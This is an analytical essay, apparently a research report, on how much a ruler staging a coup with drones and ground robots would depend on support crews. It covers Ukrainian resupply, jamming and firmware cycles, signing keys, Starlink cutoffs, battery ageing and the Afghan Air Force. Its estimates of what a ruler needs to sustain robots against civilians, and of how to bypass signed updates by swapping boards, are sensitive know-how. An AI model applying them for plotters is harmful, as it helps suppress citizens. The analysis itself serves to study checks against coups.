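Ukraine lets units earn part of their resupply. Pilots enter the coordinates and a video of each hit in a shared system, and the unit receives points for every confirmed target. At the end of the month, it can exchange the points for new FPV drones, bombers or reconnaissance drones. The assault battalion that Ukrinform describes has 12 heavy bomber crews, and their points alone covered all of the company's monthly losses with a small surplus.

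In September 2025 the government announced that units would also earn points for supply missions by ground robots. Units could choose from 10 types of robot at the time and from about 90 by mid-2026, according to The Insider. In the first seven months of 2026, units used points to order ground robots worth almost 1.9 billion hryvnias (about $42.5 million), according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces have carried out over 66,000 missions using ground robotic systems* (2026). The operator who drove Tarhan puts the cost of a robot at about a million hryvnias, while The Insider's comparison of robots with death benefits implies around 430,000. At those prices, the points bought between 1,900 and 4,400 robots, a useful addition to the 22,000 under contract but far fewer than the army needs.

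The scheme gives units an incentive to overstate their results, which is another reason to be cautious about official mission counts. It also prolongs the effects of a walkout by technicians. A unit whose workshop stops repairing drones hits fewer targets one month, so it earns fewer points and receives fewer drones the next.

A ruler could use the same system to weaken units that resist him, without arresting anyone. If units get new machines only after filming themselves carrying out orders, a unit that refuses to fire would soon run out of machines, while obedient units would grow stronger. This would work less well on technicians who can move to another unit, and it would fail if the people who check the videos also refused to obey.

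### How large a reserve a force needs

As a basic rule, the stock of spares a force needs equals its losses per day multiplied by the number of days a replacement takes to arrive. If Ukraine lost 3,350 ground robots in August, it lost about 108 a day. It would need 1,080 spare robots if resupply took 10 days, and 3,240 if it took 30.

Support crews affect both losses and delays in this calculation. If mechanics recover and repair a third of the robots that would otherwise be lost, losses fall from 108 a day to 72, and a 30-day reserve needs about 1,080 fewer robots. A slow workshop increases the reserve needed, because a brigade cannot use a robot that is waiting for its satellite terminal. If technicians stop work, the delay lasts until somebody replaces them.

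The rule works only for average days. In autumn 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines in a single assault, and Russian drones defeated them, according to Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. For a brigade that normally loses three or four robots a day, losing 28 at once would use up eight days of reserves. Commanders planning such assaults need a larger stock than the rule gives, or they have to wait for replacements afterwards.

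Some missions justify losing most of the machines sent. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots sent to rescue him, and the seventh brought him out on a journey of 64 kilometres. A ruler besieged in his palace might accept similar losses for a day or two, but he couldn't sustain them without a large reserve.

### Whether a coup would lose machines this fast

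Ukraine's losses are probably near the top of the range. Justin Bronk, a researcher at RUSI, told Forces News that Russia has the best counter-drone capabilities in the world. Few other armies have had years of daily practice, and most police forces and crowds have much less equipment. Robots in Ukraine also cross up to 20 kilometres of mud, mines and craters, and one officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions four out of five fail to reach their destination. A robot patrolling a capital would have paved streets and a workshop a few minutes away.

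Suppose a ruler has 100 ground robots and each carries out one mission a day. Preparing a replacement takes 20 hours of work, servicing a robot that returns takes one hour, and a new robot takes 14 days to arrive. These numbers are invented, but the loss rates come from Ukraine. If the ruler faces only police and civilians, the 92nd Brigade's single accident in 60 missions gives a very rough rate. If he faces loyal army units with jammers and FPV drones, the rate near Kupiansk is a better guide.

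| | Police and civilians | Loyal army units |
|---|---|---|
| Missions per robot | 60 | 3.5 |
| Robots lost per day | 1.7 | 29 |
| Spare robots needed | 23 | 400 |
| People preparing replacements | 4 | 71 |
| People servicing returning robots | 12 | 9 |
| Support crew on duty | 16 | 80 |

Against police and civilians, the ruler needs a fifth as many support workers, and three-quarters of them do routine servicing. He could also do without the factory for a long time, because a year's losses would be about 600 robots, which a defence ministry could buy before the coup as part of an ordinary order. Only the dozen or so workers who charge and inspect the robots every day could still put pressure on him, and most would be easy to replace.

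The opposition could disable robots, though. A crowd can tip a robot over or throw a blanket over its camera, and police can buy nets and jammers. Most of the disabled robots would need to be recovered rather than replaced. If protesters disabled 20 a day and each took a crew of three two hours to recover, that would add 120 hours of work a day, or 15 people, and nearly double the support crew. The recovery crews would also have to go out among the protesters, where they would see what the robots were being used for.

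With FPV drones, the number of strikes matters most. Suppose the ruler wants to hit ten targets a day. If nobody jams or shoots at his drones, 15 might be enough. Texty's workshop needed 20 to 35 minutes to prepare each drone, and at that rate one technician could prepare all 15 in a day. If each hit took 8 to 10 sorties, the ruler would need 80 to 100 drones and up to seven technicians. Drones that can finish an attack without a radio link would reduce the difference.

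Against loyal army units, the ruler would depend on far more people than against civilians. If he lost 29 robots a day, that would be about 870 a month, more than a quarter of the number Ukraine ordered each month for its entire front. The 600 robots that would last a year against civilians would be gone in three weeks. He would need factory workers, drivers and the staff of a large workshop, and any of these groups could cut the flow of replacements by stopping work. Loyal units from the same army would probably know the drones' radios and where the workshops are, an advantage Russia lacks in Ukraine.

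But a ruler in this position is fighting a civil war, and most coups don't lead to one. If Singh is right that officers join whichever side they expect to win, plotters will try to look like the likely winners before any fighting starts, and their losses will stay close to the low case. Control over replacements therefore gives support crews the most power when part of the army is already resisting, and much less when a coup meets little armed opposition, which is when a country would need them most.

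Foreign suppliers could also help check a coup in a long fight, because factories need imported parts. Nieczypor and Matuszak found that China made 98 percent of the lightest drones that Ukraine imported in 2024, and that it also supplies motors, batteries and electronics. A foreign government that disapproved of the coup could stop such exports, but Russia's experience suggests that this would be a weak check. The Insider reports that half of the 20 Russian robot makers it lists are under American sanctions, yet they still get their components from abroad, mainly from China.

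## Software updates and the contest with jamming

A stockpile of charged drones can become much less useful within a few months if the other side learns to jam them. An army that faces jamming has to keep changing its drones' software and radios. The engineers who make these changes are few compared with the drivers and factory workers who replace lost machines. Because they are few, a ruler might depend heavily on them, or he might find them easy to replace.

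### How each side answers the other

A remotely operated drone needs a radio link to receive commands and send back video. Many larger drones also navigate by satellite signals, which are weak by the time they reach the drone. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise or sends false ones that lead the drone off course.

Jamming also disrupts the radios of the side that does it, so specialists try to find out which signals the enemy's drones use. RUSI's *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, published in January 2025, describes how soldiers detect, record and analyse enemy transmissions, then program their own equipment to match. Many newer jammers are software-defined radios, which soldiers can reprogram for a different job, so the jamming side often needs no new hardware.

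The drones' owners then notice they are losing more drones and have to work out why. They change the radio or the firmware, test the new version and install it, and the enemy starts recording again.

### How long a change stays useful

Since 2024, estimates of this cycle's length have ranged from weeks to months. In March 2024, Nick Reynolds, a researcher in land warfare, put it at "maybe a six week learning cycle" in RUSI's *UK firm supports Ukrainian armed forces in drone tech race*. In summer 2025 the drone analyst Samuel Bendett estimated two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, while the war correspondent David Kirichenko thought a few months was typical. Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone project, said in September 2026 that technology at the front can change within several months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. One of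 Molloy's interviewees spoke of weekly changes in the technological race as a whole, though no single drone needs a new radio every week.

The clearest dates for updates are for the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed attack drone. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces its anti-jamming satellite receivers. Russia was using new designs by January 2025, by March and again about three months later, so a better receiver arrived every two or three months. Even so, a Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

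These intervals measure how often engineers change something. An old version may keep working for longer, usually becoming less effective gradually. Livingstone (2026), in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*, reports that Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed. Older Shaheds are easier to stop, but Ukraine still needs a jammer in the right place.

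Interception figures give an idea of how fast an unchanged weapon loses effectiveness. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that nearly half of Russia's jet-powered drones got past Ukrainian defences in early summer 2026, and fewer than a quarter did a few months later. Interceptors and jammers work differently, but if jamming has a similar effect, a force that stopped updating its drones would lose perhaps half their effectiveness over a season, rather than all of it at once.

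### Who makes the changes

In Ukraine, units make many of the changes themselves. The Modern War Institute study found that the battalion workshops that adapt drones to new jamming also install software updates on their own. Some write the software too. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes a January 2026 visit to a workshop where a strike unit's engineers develop custom firmware and work directly with private developers. Some Ukrainian firmware is adapted from open programs that civilian hobbyists use, so a ruler who lost his engineers could find other people who already know those programs.

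Manufacturers can also respond quickly. In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit asked Evolve Dynamics, a British drone maker, for a change that would make its equipment safer for the pilot. The company sent instructions for a solution, and the unit adopted it within 24 hours of asking, according to The Star's *Helping to keep Ukraine’s drones in the sky* (2024). Evolve Dynamics had only about 100 drones in Ukraine at the time, which must have made it easier to help individual units.

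Russia changes the Geran drone mostly at two factories. In November 2023 one of the drones carried a mobile phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin. CSIS thinks students at a technical college may have built it. By early 2025 the modem was part of a standard module, and by the end of that year engineers had moved it inside the drone's body. Russia could use the modem throughout the two years it took to make it a built-in component.

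Armies often take longer to adopt a good idea widely than to come up with it. Molloy reports that Ukrainians copied Russia's first fibre-optic drones within a week of a Ukrainian expert identifying them in March 2024. But Ukraine's army did not receive its first deliveries of such drones until April 2025, according to Nieczypor and Matuszak. They also found that Ukraine's drone branch was flying more than 250 models, so engineers may have to adapt and test the same fix many times.

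### Drones that need less radio

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a glass cable, about as thin as a hair, that carries the operator's commands and the video. It has no radio link to jam, so the crew doesn't need new radio software whenever the enemy changes its jammers. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic models now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20 percent.

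The cable creates other work, because each flight uses up a spool that somebody has to wind, transport and fit. The drone also needs a larger battery, carries less explosive and can snag its cable on trees. Molloy reports that the usual range in January 2026 was 15 to 25 kilometres. If a force flew 1,000 drones a day, 70 percent of them with 20 kilometres of cable, it would use 14,000 kilometres of fibre a day. Nieczypor and Matuszak put China's share of the available fibre at around 90 percent in 2025. A force using cable would need fewer radio engineers but more suppliers and spool handlers.

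A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable also still needs someone to steer it from the other end, so a ruler who uses fibre to avoid jamming continues to depend on pilots.

Onboard guidance can reduce the need for both. In the simplest form, the operator picks a target on his screen and the drone steers itself over the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often strongest. Nieczypor and Matuszak wrote in October 2025 that poor camera images still made it hard for such drones to recognise and follow targets, and that the software couldn't reliably steer them into a chosen weak spot on a tank. A Ukrainian weapons officer told Watling that his pilots would never use automatic target lock while they still had video, except against a few kinds of target, because the lock made them much less effective.

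That seems to contradict the CSIS finding that drones with autonomous navigation need far fewer attempts per hit, but the two comparisons probably involve different conditions. A skilled pilot may well beat the software when the picture is clear, but can't hit anything once the screen goes blank. The software has also had more than a year to improve since Watling's interviews.

Drones can also find their way to the target area without satellites. Some Gerans now compare the ground below with stored images of the terrain (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). This makes jamming less useful, but someone has to prepare and load the images, and snow or new ruins may put them out of date. Cameras need cleaning and testing, and recognition software needs retraining when targets change their appearance. A ruler who used such drones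 only in his own capital could keep the images current more easily, since his staff could photograph the same few districts as often as they liked.

### A few engineers and a great many drones

Suppose five engineers need two weeks, or about 400 hours of work, to write and check a fix. Their work stays the same whether the force has 100 drones of one model or 10,000. Installing the fix by cable on 10,000 drones, at five minutes each, would take technicians another 833 hours. If the drones are switched on and connected to a network, one person could send the update to all of them in an afternoon.

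A central update system removes the need for far more technicians than engineers. Five engineers who refuse to work could, in principle, let a whole fleet go out of date, but a ruler needs to find only five others to replace them. Their power to obstruct him depends on whether they know something that nobody else does. A team is in a stronger position if it has spent years patching an undocumented program than if it maintains firmware that thousands of hobbyists understand.

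How much a ruler needs the engineers also depends on whether anyone is jamming his drones. Protesters and ordinary police have no laboratories for analysing radio signals, so against them he could probably keep the software he started with. Army units that oppose him, though, may already have the same model of drone in their own stores, and could then start work on a jammer without first having to record the drone's signals. The engineers, like the workers who replace lost drones, therefore matter most to a ruler who is fighting part of his own army.

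### Who holds the key

Many phones and computers install only software with a valid digital signature, and armies can build drones that do the same. The developer's computer reduces the new software to a short code, or fingerprint, and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. Each drone contains a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't produce them. If someone changes a single character of the software, its fingerprint no longer matches the signature and the drone doesn't install the update.

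Signing updates stops outsiders from loading their own software onto the drones, but it also concentrates power. If one office holds the secret key, plotters need to control only that office. They may not even need its staff to cooperate, because keys are often stored in a small device that a soldier can carry away. A well-designed device, however, also requires passwords from several people.

A government can reduce this risk by requiring several institutions to approve each update. The defence ministry, the manufacturer, a court, a committee of parliament and a military inspectorate might each hold one key, with the drones accepting an update only if at least three have signed. If *n* institutions hold keys and *k* must sign, plotters need *k* of them, and *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to block an update. Three refusals would therefore block an update in this example, while requiring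 all five signatures would give every institution a veto.

The table shows how this affects the risks if each institution has a 20 percent chance of siding with the plotters and is unreachable 10 percent of the time, for example because its building has no power. Both percentages are invented.

| Signatures needed | Chance that plotters get enough | Chance that a legitimate update gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
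| 1 of 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 6% | 1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring signatures from three of five institutions is better than relying on a single key, both for preventing a coup and for getting updates to the army in wartime. Requiring all five would make a coup much harder, but it would also leave the army waiting for updates during a war. The calculated chances of plotters getting enough signatures are too low, however, because they are based on each institution deciding independently. If Singh is right about how coups work, each institution will try to guess what the others will do, and all five might quickly sign for a plotter who looks likely to win.

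Withholding a signature also has no effect on software that the drones already have. If that software obeys whoever commands the force, the plotters can keep using it. They need new signatures only to counter jamming or to change what the machines are allowed to do, such as removing a ban on flying near parliament. A stricter design would make the software expire unless the institutions renewed it every week or two. The institutions could then stop a force that plotters already controlled by refusing to renew its software. But a foreign enemy would also have a reason to attack the renewal system, which is probably why an army would hesitate to adopt this design.

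Technicians are a weak point in any such system. According to the Modern War Institute study, Ukrainian workshops already remove tracking features that came with their drones. A technician with physical access to a drone may also be able to replace its whole control board. If each replacement took half an hour, 100 technicians would need a little over six eight-hour days to convert 10,000 drones. A ruler who lacked the keys would therefore need his technicians more than one who held the keys. Signing could strengthen the technicians' position if they understood what he was asking them to do.

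Requiring a court to sign every software update would slow down legitimate work, because units that change their radios within hours to counter jamming can't wait for a signature. One compromise would be to let technicians adjust the radio freely and to require signatures only for the software that determines whose orders a machine accepts and where it may fire. The two kinds of software would have to run separately, or someone could use a radio update to alter the protected software.

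### When a supplier switches the service off

Signed updates control which software can be installed on a machine, but some machines also need a service that a company can withdraw. The best-known example is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukraine uses it to operate some of its long-range drones and many of its ground robots.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown of Starlink over part of the front in September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking territory in the Kherson region. It cited three people familiar with the order, according to Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025). Brovko's *Reuters*, a summary of the story for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, adds that engineers in California deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian drones and artillery lost their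 connections, and the shutdown hampered a plan to surround Russian troops at Beryslav. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate, so the order remains in dispute.

Musk's biographer first wrote that Musk ordered Starlink coverage near Crimea switched off to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused a request to activate it, and the biographer corrected his account.

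There is better evidence that SpaceX blocked Russian users' access to Starlink in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. The Institute for the Study of War judged that the block was already making it harder for Russia to strike Ukrainian supply lines at long range but was unlikely to stop attacks closer to the front. Russia had been developing other connections since late 2025, including networks in which drones relay signals for one another, and was looking for a substitute for Starlink.

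Ukrainian commanders worry about the same dependence. UNITED24 Media reports that Yurii Fedorenko, who leads the Achilles drone brigade, warned in September 2026 that without a replacement for Starlink "we could lose the effectiveness of a significant number of strike crews".

Cutting off internet service can disrupt a force much faster than a technicians' strike, because a force can't stockpile internet service as it can batteries. A foreign company might therefore be able to block a coup that relies on its network, but it might instead keep the plotters connected and cut off their opponents. A ruler who expects trouble can choose drones that use cables, onboard guidance or his own network.

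The Kherson report is also evidence about whether engineers would refuse orders. If it is accurate, engineers who had the power to delay an order that affected a battle carried it out. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia* reports that the senior engineer told colleagues, "We have to do this." This is one disputed case, and cutting off a foreign army is very different from helping to overthrow one's own government. Still, it suggests that the company's owner may hold the veto, rather than the few engineers who run its systems.

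### What AI can take over

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little help. In late 2026 they often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. They seem well suited to changing drone firmware, especially where the original code is public. If a ruler's five engineers walked out, an agent and one or two people who understood drones could probably do much of their programming.

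Before anyone can write a fix, someone has to learn how the enemy is jamming. AI can sort recordings of radio signals, but people usually place the receivers and bring back captured jammers for study. Sensors on the drones could collect some of the data automatically. AI can also speed up jamming. RUSI's study of electronic warfare describes algorithms that can produce large numbers of jamming signals, each tailored to its target. If both sides use AI, each software version may stay effective for less time, and the support crew may have to install updates more often.

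Testing is harder to automate. A simulation can find many programming errors, but it can't fully reproduce a loose antenna or an unfamiliar jammer, so someone still has to take drones to a field and fly them. An agent could analyse each flight and suggest the next change within minutes. The people in the field would need to know how to launch and recover a drone, which a ruler could teach much more quickly than firmware design.

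How much a coding agent speeds up updates depends on how long the other steps take. In a hypothetical two-week cycle, collecting signals takes three days, writing the fix five, testing two and installation four. If the agent cuts the writing to half a day, the cycle falls from 14 days to nine and a half. That is a useful advantage over an enemy without AI, but collecting signals, testing and installation still take nine of those days.

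Installing updates on machines that are always connected, such as ground robots on guard duty, could take almost no work. A ruler who had the signing keys, a coding agent and a fleet of connected robots would need very few people to keep the software current. Boxed FPV drones take more labor because they have no power until someone fits a battery, and they may be scattered across dozens of depots. People have to unpack them, connect them, load the new version and check that it works. Most of that takes only a cable and a set of instructions, but when an update fails and a drone won't start, the depot needs either someone who can find the fault or enough spare drones to put that one aside.

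## How long a drone force lasts without its support crews

If every technician in a drone force stopped work on the same day, most of its stored drones would still fly the next morning. How long they remained useful would depend on how quickly they deteriorated in storage and wore out in use, and how soon an opponent found a way to defeat them.

### Batteries on the shelf

A lithium cell ages even when nobody uses it. *Impact of temperature and state-of-charge* (Asiri, Kedhim and colleagues, 2025) explains that the liquid inside slowly reacts with the negative electrode and leaves a film on it. The film uses up lithium, so the cell stores less energy, and raises the cell's resistance, which makes it harder to deliver power. Heat and a high charge both speed up the reaction.

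In the simplest theory, the film slows its own growth, so the capacity loss increases with the square root of time. A cell that loses 5 percent of its capacity in the first year would lose 10 percent after four years. *A decade of insights* (Lam, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 232 commercial cells, some stored for 13 years, and most types didn't follow the rule. Some cells containing lithium cobalt oxide, a common material in lithium-polymer packs, lost capacity at a steady or increasing rate. One type of Panasonic cell, stored half charged at 24°C, took 231 weeks to lose 10 percent. The standard method of extrapolating from hotter storage had predicted 128 weeks.

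Fully charged cells age faster, but estimates of how much faster vary widely. *Linking Calendar and Cycle Ageing in Lithium-Ion Batteries through Consistent Parameterisation* (2026) reports a simulation in which a fully charged cell lost a fifth of its capacity in five months at 25°C, and in little more than two months at 40°C. A cell at 10°C and 30 percent charge lost only 7 percent in a year. *Analysis of Lithium-ion Battery Cells Degradation Based on Different Manufacturers* (2020) measured much slower ageing in two makes of fully charged cell, which lost 8 and 12 percent after 30 months at 35°C. But both were iron-phosphate cells, a long-lived chemistry that few small drones use. For a drone pack, five months is therefore probably a pessimistic estimate and 30 months an optimistic one.

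Manufacturers are also cautious about battery storage. *Analysis of Ageing Effect on Li-Polymer Batteries* gives the storage limits for one high-current cell: up to 45°C for a month, up to 30°C for three months, and 15 to 25°C for six months, the longest period listed.

A ruler who expects support crews to strike therefore has to choose whether to store the drones' batteries half charged or fully charged. Half-charged batteries in a cool room could last for years, but somebody has to charge them before the drones can fly. Fully charged batteries are ready at once but might lose a fifth of their capacity within months. That would cut a 20-minute flight to about 16 minutes, which is still enough to cross much of a capital.

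Capacity can be a misleading guide to whether an old battery will still fly a drone, though, because a drone draws energy quickly. *Calendar Aging Triggers Critical Performance Degradation of Lithium Primary Batteries* describes tests on non-rechargeable cells after ten years in storage. Under a light load they had lost about 1.2 percent a year, but in the most demanding test they delivered only 66 percent of their original capacity. Rechargeable packs have a different chemistry, but their resistance also rises with age, so an old pack might pass a voltage check and then fail at take-off.

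Lam and colleagues also found large differences between cells of the same type in identical storage, and one bad cell can spoil a six-cell pack. If 3 percent of cells have gone bad (an invented figure), the chance that all six are good is 0.97⁶, or 83 percent, so about one pack in six has a fault. A technician with a load tester would remove those packs, but without one, the ruler would only be able to identify them after the drones crashed.

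### Motors, seals and explosives

There is much less published evidence on how a stored drone's other parts age. An electric motor kept dry has few parts that deteriorate, mainly its bearings. Rubber seals harden over several years, which matters more for ground robots and petrol-engined drones than for small electric ones. Factory-made military explosives usually keep for decades, and both armies in Ukraine have fired Soviet-era shells. Munitions adapted by hand in workshops are probably less predictable.

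Production dates on Russian weapons show how long some of them were stored before use. According to an analysis by Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, Iskander missiles that landed in June 2026 were made in 2025, so they had waited at least five months (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). Shahed drones usually arrived 5 to 15 days after manufacture. Russia may be firing Shaheds as fast as it can make them, so the short gap doesn't show how long they can be stored.

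The batteries in a stored electric drone will probably fail before its other parts, but even they should last for months. A force of FPV drones could therefore stay dangerous for most of that time without its technicians, because each drone has to work only once.

### Wear in use

Reusable machines wear out much sooner. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle for Laser Based Biomedical Sensor Development* mentions in passing that lithium-polymer drone packs last 400 to 500 charges. Hard use probably reduces that number. According to *A System-Level Review of Bio-Inspired Technologies for Next-Generation UAVs*, the heavy currents drawn during take-off and hovering damage the electrodes, and a temperature difference of only 3°C within a cell can greatly speed up its ageing.

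Charging docks save labour, but they don't stop batteries from wearing out. Suppose a walking robot patrols for 90 minutes, charges itself for an hour and repeats this around the clock, using 9.6 charges a day. If its battery pack lasts for 400 to 500 charges, somebody has to replace it after six or seven weeks. A robot that stands guard and charges once a day could go more than a year before needing a new pack.

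Without support crews, the first problems may be mechanical faults, such as the bolts that shake loose on Ukraine's armed robots. A ruler who lost his crews could make his robots last longer by moving them less, but robots parked outside a ministry can't break up a crowd a few streets away.

### Drones that are out of date on delivery

A drone in perfect condition can be useless if the enemy jams its radio. Taras Chmut, head of the Ukrainian military charity Come Back Alive, called this a major problem for a state that buys drones in bulk for storage. By the time a drone reaches the user, he said, "few people need it anymore", and the army recycles it or strips it for parts. LB.ua (2025), which reported his remarks, also explains why a brigade can't buy 10,000 drones and use them gradually. It might fly the first hundred successfully, but then the enemy finds a countermeasure and the rest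 are stuck in the warehouse.

Serhii Sternenko, who runs a large drone charity, claimed that more than half of the two million FPV drones supplied by the state were sitting in warehouses, unfit for use (Haladei, 2025, *Up to 60% of state-ordered FPV drones unusable or require reworking*). He blamed delivery delays of one to six months and the specifications set by the General Staff. He also complained that some drones were faulty from the start, with motors attached the wrong way round (NV, *Most government-ordered FPV drones are unusable or need overhaul, Sternenko says*). His charity competes with the state as a supplier of drones, so he has some reason to stress the state's failures. His figure also combines badly made drones with obsolete ones.

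A force without technicians couldn't refit its outdated drones, though many can be made useful again. TechRadar's *The second life of drones* reports that a frequency stayed useful for six months in 2023 and now lasts three or less. Sternenko's foundation runs a workshop, ReDrone, that replaces old video transmitters with ones on frequencies the Russians jam less. It refits up to 2,000 drones a month, according to the same article. At that rate, the workshop would need more than 40 years to refit a million drones.

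European armies face the same problem in peacetime. In RUSI's *Europe struggles to stockpile fast-changing drones* (2026), the analyst Bob Tollast warns that sending a few hundred drones at a time won't achieve much if nobody can modify them quickly.

However, a drone that Russian jamming has made obsolete at the front may work perfectly well in a coup, over a city where nobody is jamming its frequency. A warehouse of rejected drones is therefore a larger reserve for plotters than for the army that rejected them, not counting drones with defects such as motors installed backwards. Governments that want to prevent coups have a reason to keep track of their outdated drones as well as their new ones.

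### The Afghan Air Force

The best natural experiment on losing a support crew comes from the Afghan air force, which flew piloted aircraft. The United States built the force and hired contractors to do most of the repairs, then withdrew them along with its troops in 2021. The contractors left because of the withdrawal, not because they refused to work.

*Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit by SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, found that Afghans did 95 percent of the maintenance on the Russian-made Mi-17 helicopter, 40 percent on two types of light plane and 30 percent or less on the other four types. SIGAR first issued the audit as a secret report in January 2021. Official lists of mechanics did not always show who did the work. In September 2019 the air force had 152 people in Black Hawk maintenance posts, but contractors did all the maintenance, according to Defense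 One's *Declassified Report Details Afghan Air Force Reliance on Contractors*.

In January 2021 the American-led command that trained the Afghan air force judged that no aircraft type could stay effective in combat for more than a few months without contractors. The exact time would depend on spare parts, local skills and when the contractors left. The number of contractors, excluding those who worked on the Mi-17, fell from 409 in April to 101 in June, according to SIGAR (2021).

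Readiness fell in June for five of the seven aircraft types, but SIGAR published percentages for only two. The AC-208, a light attack plane, fell from 93 percent in April and May to 63 percent, and the Black Hawk fell from 77 to 39 percent. The table combines SIGAR's other figures for each type. "Usable" includes aircraft in short-term repair, so a fleet could be entirely usable and still miss its readiness target.

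| Aircraft | Afghan share of maintenance, March 2020 | Contractors, April and June 2021 | Usable on 30 June 2021 | Met readiness target, April–June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter | 30% or less | 198, then 56 | 33 of 45 | No |
| MD-530 attack helicopter | 30% or less | 106, then 26 | 43 of 50 | No |
| A-29 attack plane | 30% or less | 39, then 3 | 23 of 23 | No |
| C-130 transport plane | 30% or less | 25, then 4 | 3 of 4 | Yes |
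| C-208 light transport plane | 40% | 41, then 12 (with AC-208) | 23 of 23 | No |
| AC-208 light attack plane | 40% | 41, then 12 (with C-208) | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Mi-17 helicopter | 95% | unknown, then 66 | 32 of 56 | Yes |

Broadly, the aircraft types that depended most on contractors suffered most, but there are exceptions. The C-130 met its target despite having few Afghan mechanics. The AC-208 lost almost a third of its readiness in a month, even though on paper it had more qualified Afghan mechanics than it needed at every level.

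Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, later told SIGAR that every aircraft with battle damage or a maintenance problem stopped flying once the contractors had gone. He said 60 percent of the Black Hawks were out of action "in a matter of months", which agrees well with the 39 percent readiness in June. *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force?*, by Cunningham and Windrem, who both worked at SIGAR, concludes that an air force without constant support will collapse in weeks. That seems a little too strong. The paper also reports that pilots had flown nearly a quarter of all Afghan military aircraft out of the country by the time Kabul fell on 15 August, so at least that many could still fly about two months after most of the contractors had left.

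### What else went wrong in Afghanistan

The contractors left during a Taliban offensive, so their departure can't fully explain the Afghan Air Force's decline. American airstrikes had fallen by 78 percent in 2020, which left the Afghan Air Force with more to do, and by mid-2021 every aircraft type was flying at least 25 percent beyond its recommended maintenance intervals. Crews flew the remaining aircraft harder as their number fell, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure*.

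Total flying, however, hardly increased. The air force flew 11,346 hours from April to June 2021, compared with 11,302 in the previous three months and 13,933 in the third quarter of 2020. More flying therefore probably didn't cause June's drop in readiness, unless crews flew most of the quarter's hours that month. Overdue maintenance and battle damage are better alternative explanations, but both matter much more when fewer people can do repairs.

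The Afghan state was also collapsing. Many soldiers had gone unpaid for months, and the Taliban were assassinating pilots. Ata Mohammed Noor, a northern warlord, said most of the planes couldn't fly and most had run out of ammunition (Gannon, 2022, *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout*). A strike by support crews in a working country, by contrast, would begin with full warehouses and a functioning payroll.

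The Afghan case was milder than a strike in other ways too. The government had over a year's notice that the contractors might leave, and a quarter of them were still there in June. Some kept advising by video after they left, but John Sopko, the head of SIGAR, doubted that this would be enough. "You've got to be there sometimes," he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog*. Striking technicians would give no notice or advice, and might take the manuals with them.

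The biggest difference between the Afghan aircraft and small drones is complexity. A basic Afghan mechanic needed English lessons and 600 hours of training, then 18 to 24 months of work to qualify for the intermediate course. Commanders of the air force's elite sister unit, the Special Mission Wing, expected its mechanics to take about six years to switch from the Mi-17 to the Black Hawk. Learning to repair a quadcopter takes far less time, and its owner can throw it away when it breaks. The Afghan case is good evidence for what would happen to a ruler who relied on Reapers, weaker evidence for heavy ground robots, and almost no evidence for FPV drones.

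### A fleet that nobody repairs

In a simple model, a fraction *f* of the working machines fails each month and nobody repairs them. A force that starts with *N* machines then has *N*(1 − *f*)*ᵗ* left after *t* months. With 100 machines and a monthly failure rate of 15 percent, 85 are left after one month, 72 after two and 38 after six. Half have failed after a little over four months.

The 15 percent figure is only an illustration. In June 2021 the AC-208 lost 32 percent of its previous readiness and the Black Hawk lost 49 percent, so the two right-hand columns of the table roughly represent those aircraft. A robot that mostly stands still might lose less than 5 percent.

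| Machines left out of 100 after | 5% fail per month | 15% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 99 | 96 | 92 | 85 |
| One month | 95 | 85 | 70 | 50 |
| Three months | 86 | 61 | 34 | 13 |
| Six months | 74 | 38 | 12 | 2 |
| One year | 54 | 14 | 1 | 0 |

Each doubling of the number of machines bought in advance adds only a fixed amount of time. If 15 percent of the robots stop working each month, a ruler who needs 100 working robots can last just over four months if he starts with 200, and eight and a half if he starts with 400. At the Black Hawk's rate, each doubling would add only one month.

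The model assumes that the remaining machines work no harder as others fail, which wasn't true in Afghanistan. If the ruler insists on the same number of patrols every day, about 15 robots keep breaking down each month, even as the fleet shrinks. Only ten of his 100 robots are left after six months, and the last fails during the seventh.

The estimate may also be too pessimistic. Robots with manufacturing faults tend to break early, so the survivors may be sturdier than average. The ruler can keep some machines in storage, where they hardly wear. Strikes are also rarely complete. If enough technicians stay to repair half the failures, the net loss is 7.5 percent a month, and 63 out of 100 machines are still working after six months.

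He could also replace machines instead of repairing them. Fifteen new robots a month would keep a force of 100 at full strength with no repairs, although somebody would have to unpack them and load their software. Replacement is the main weakness of the argument from wear, because an owner needs mechanics less when machines are cheaper.

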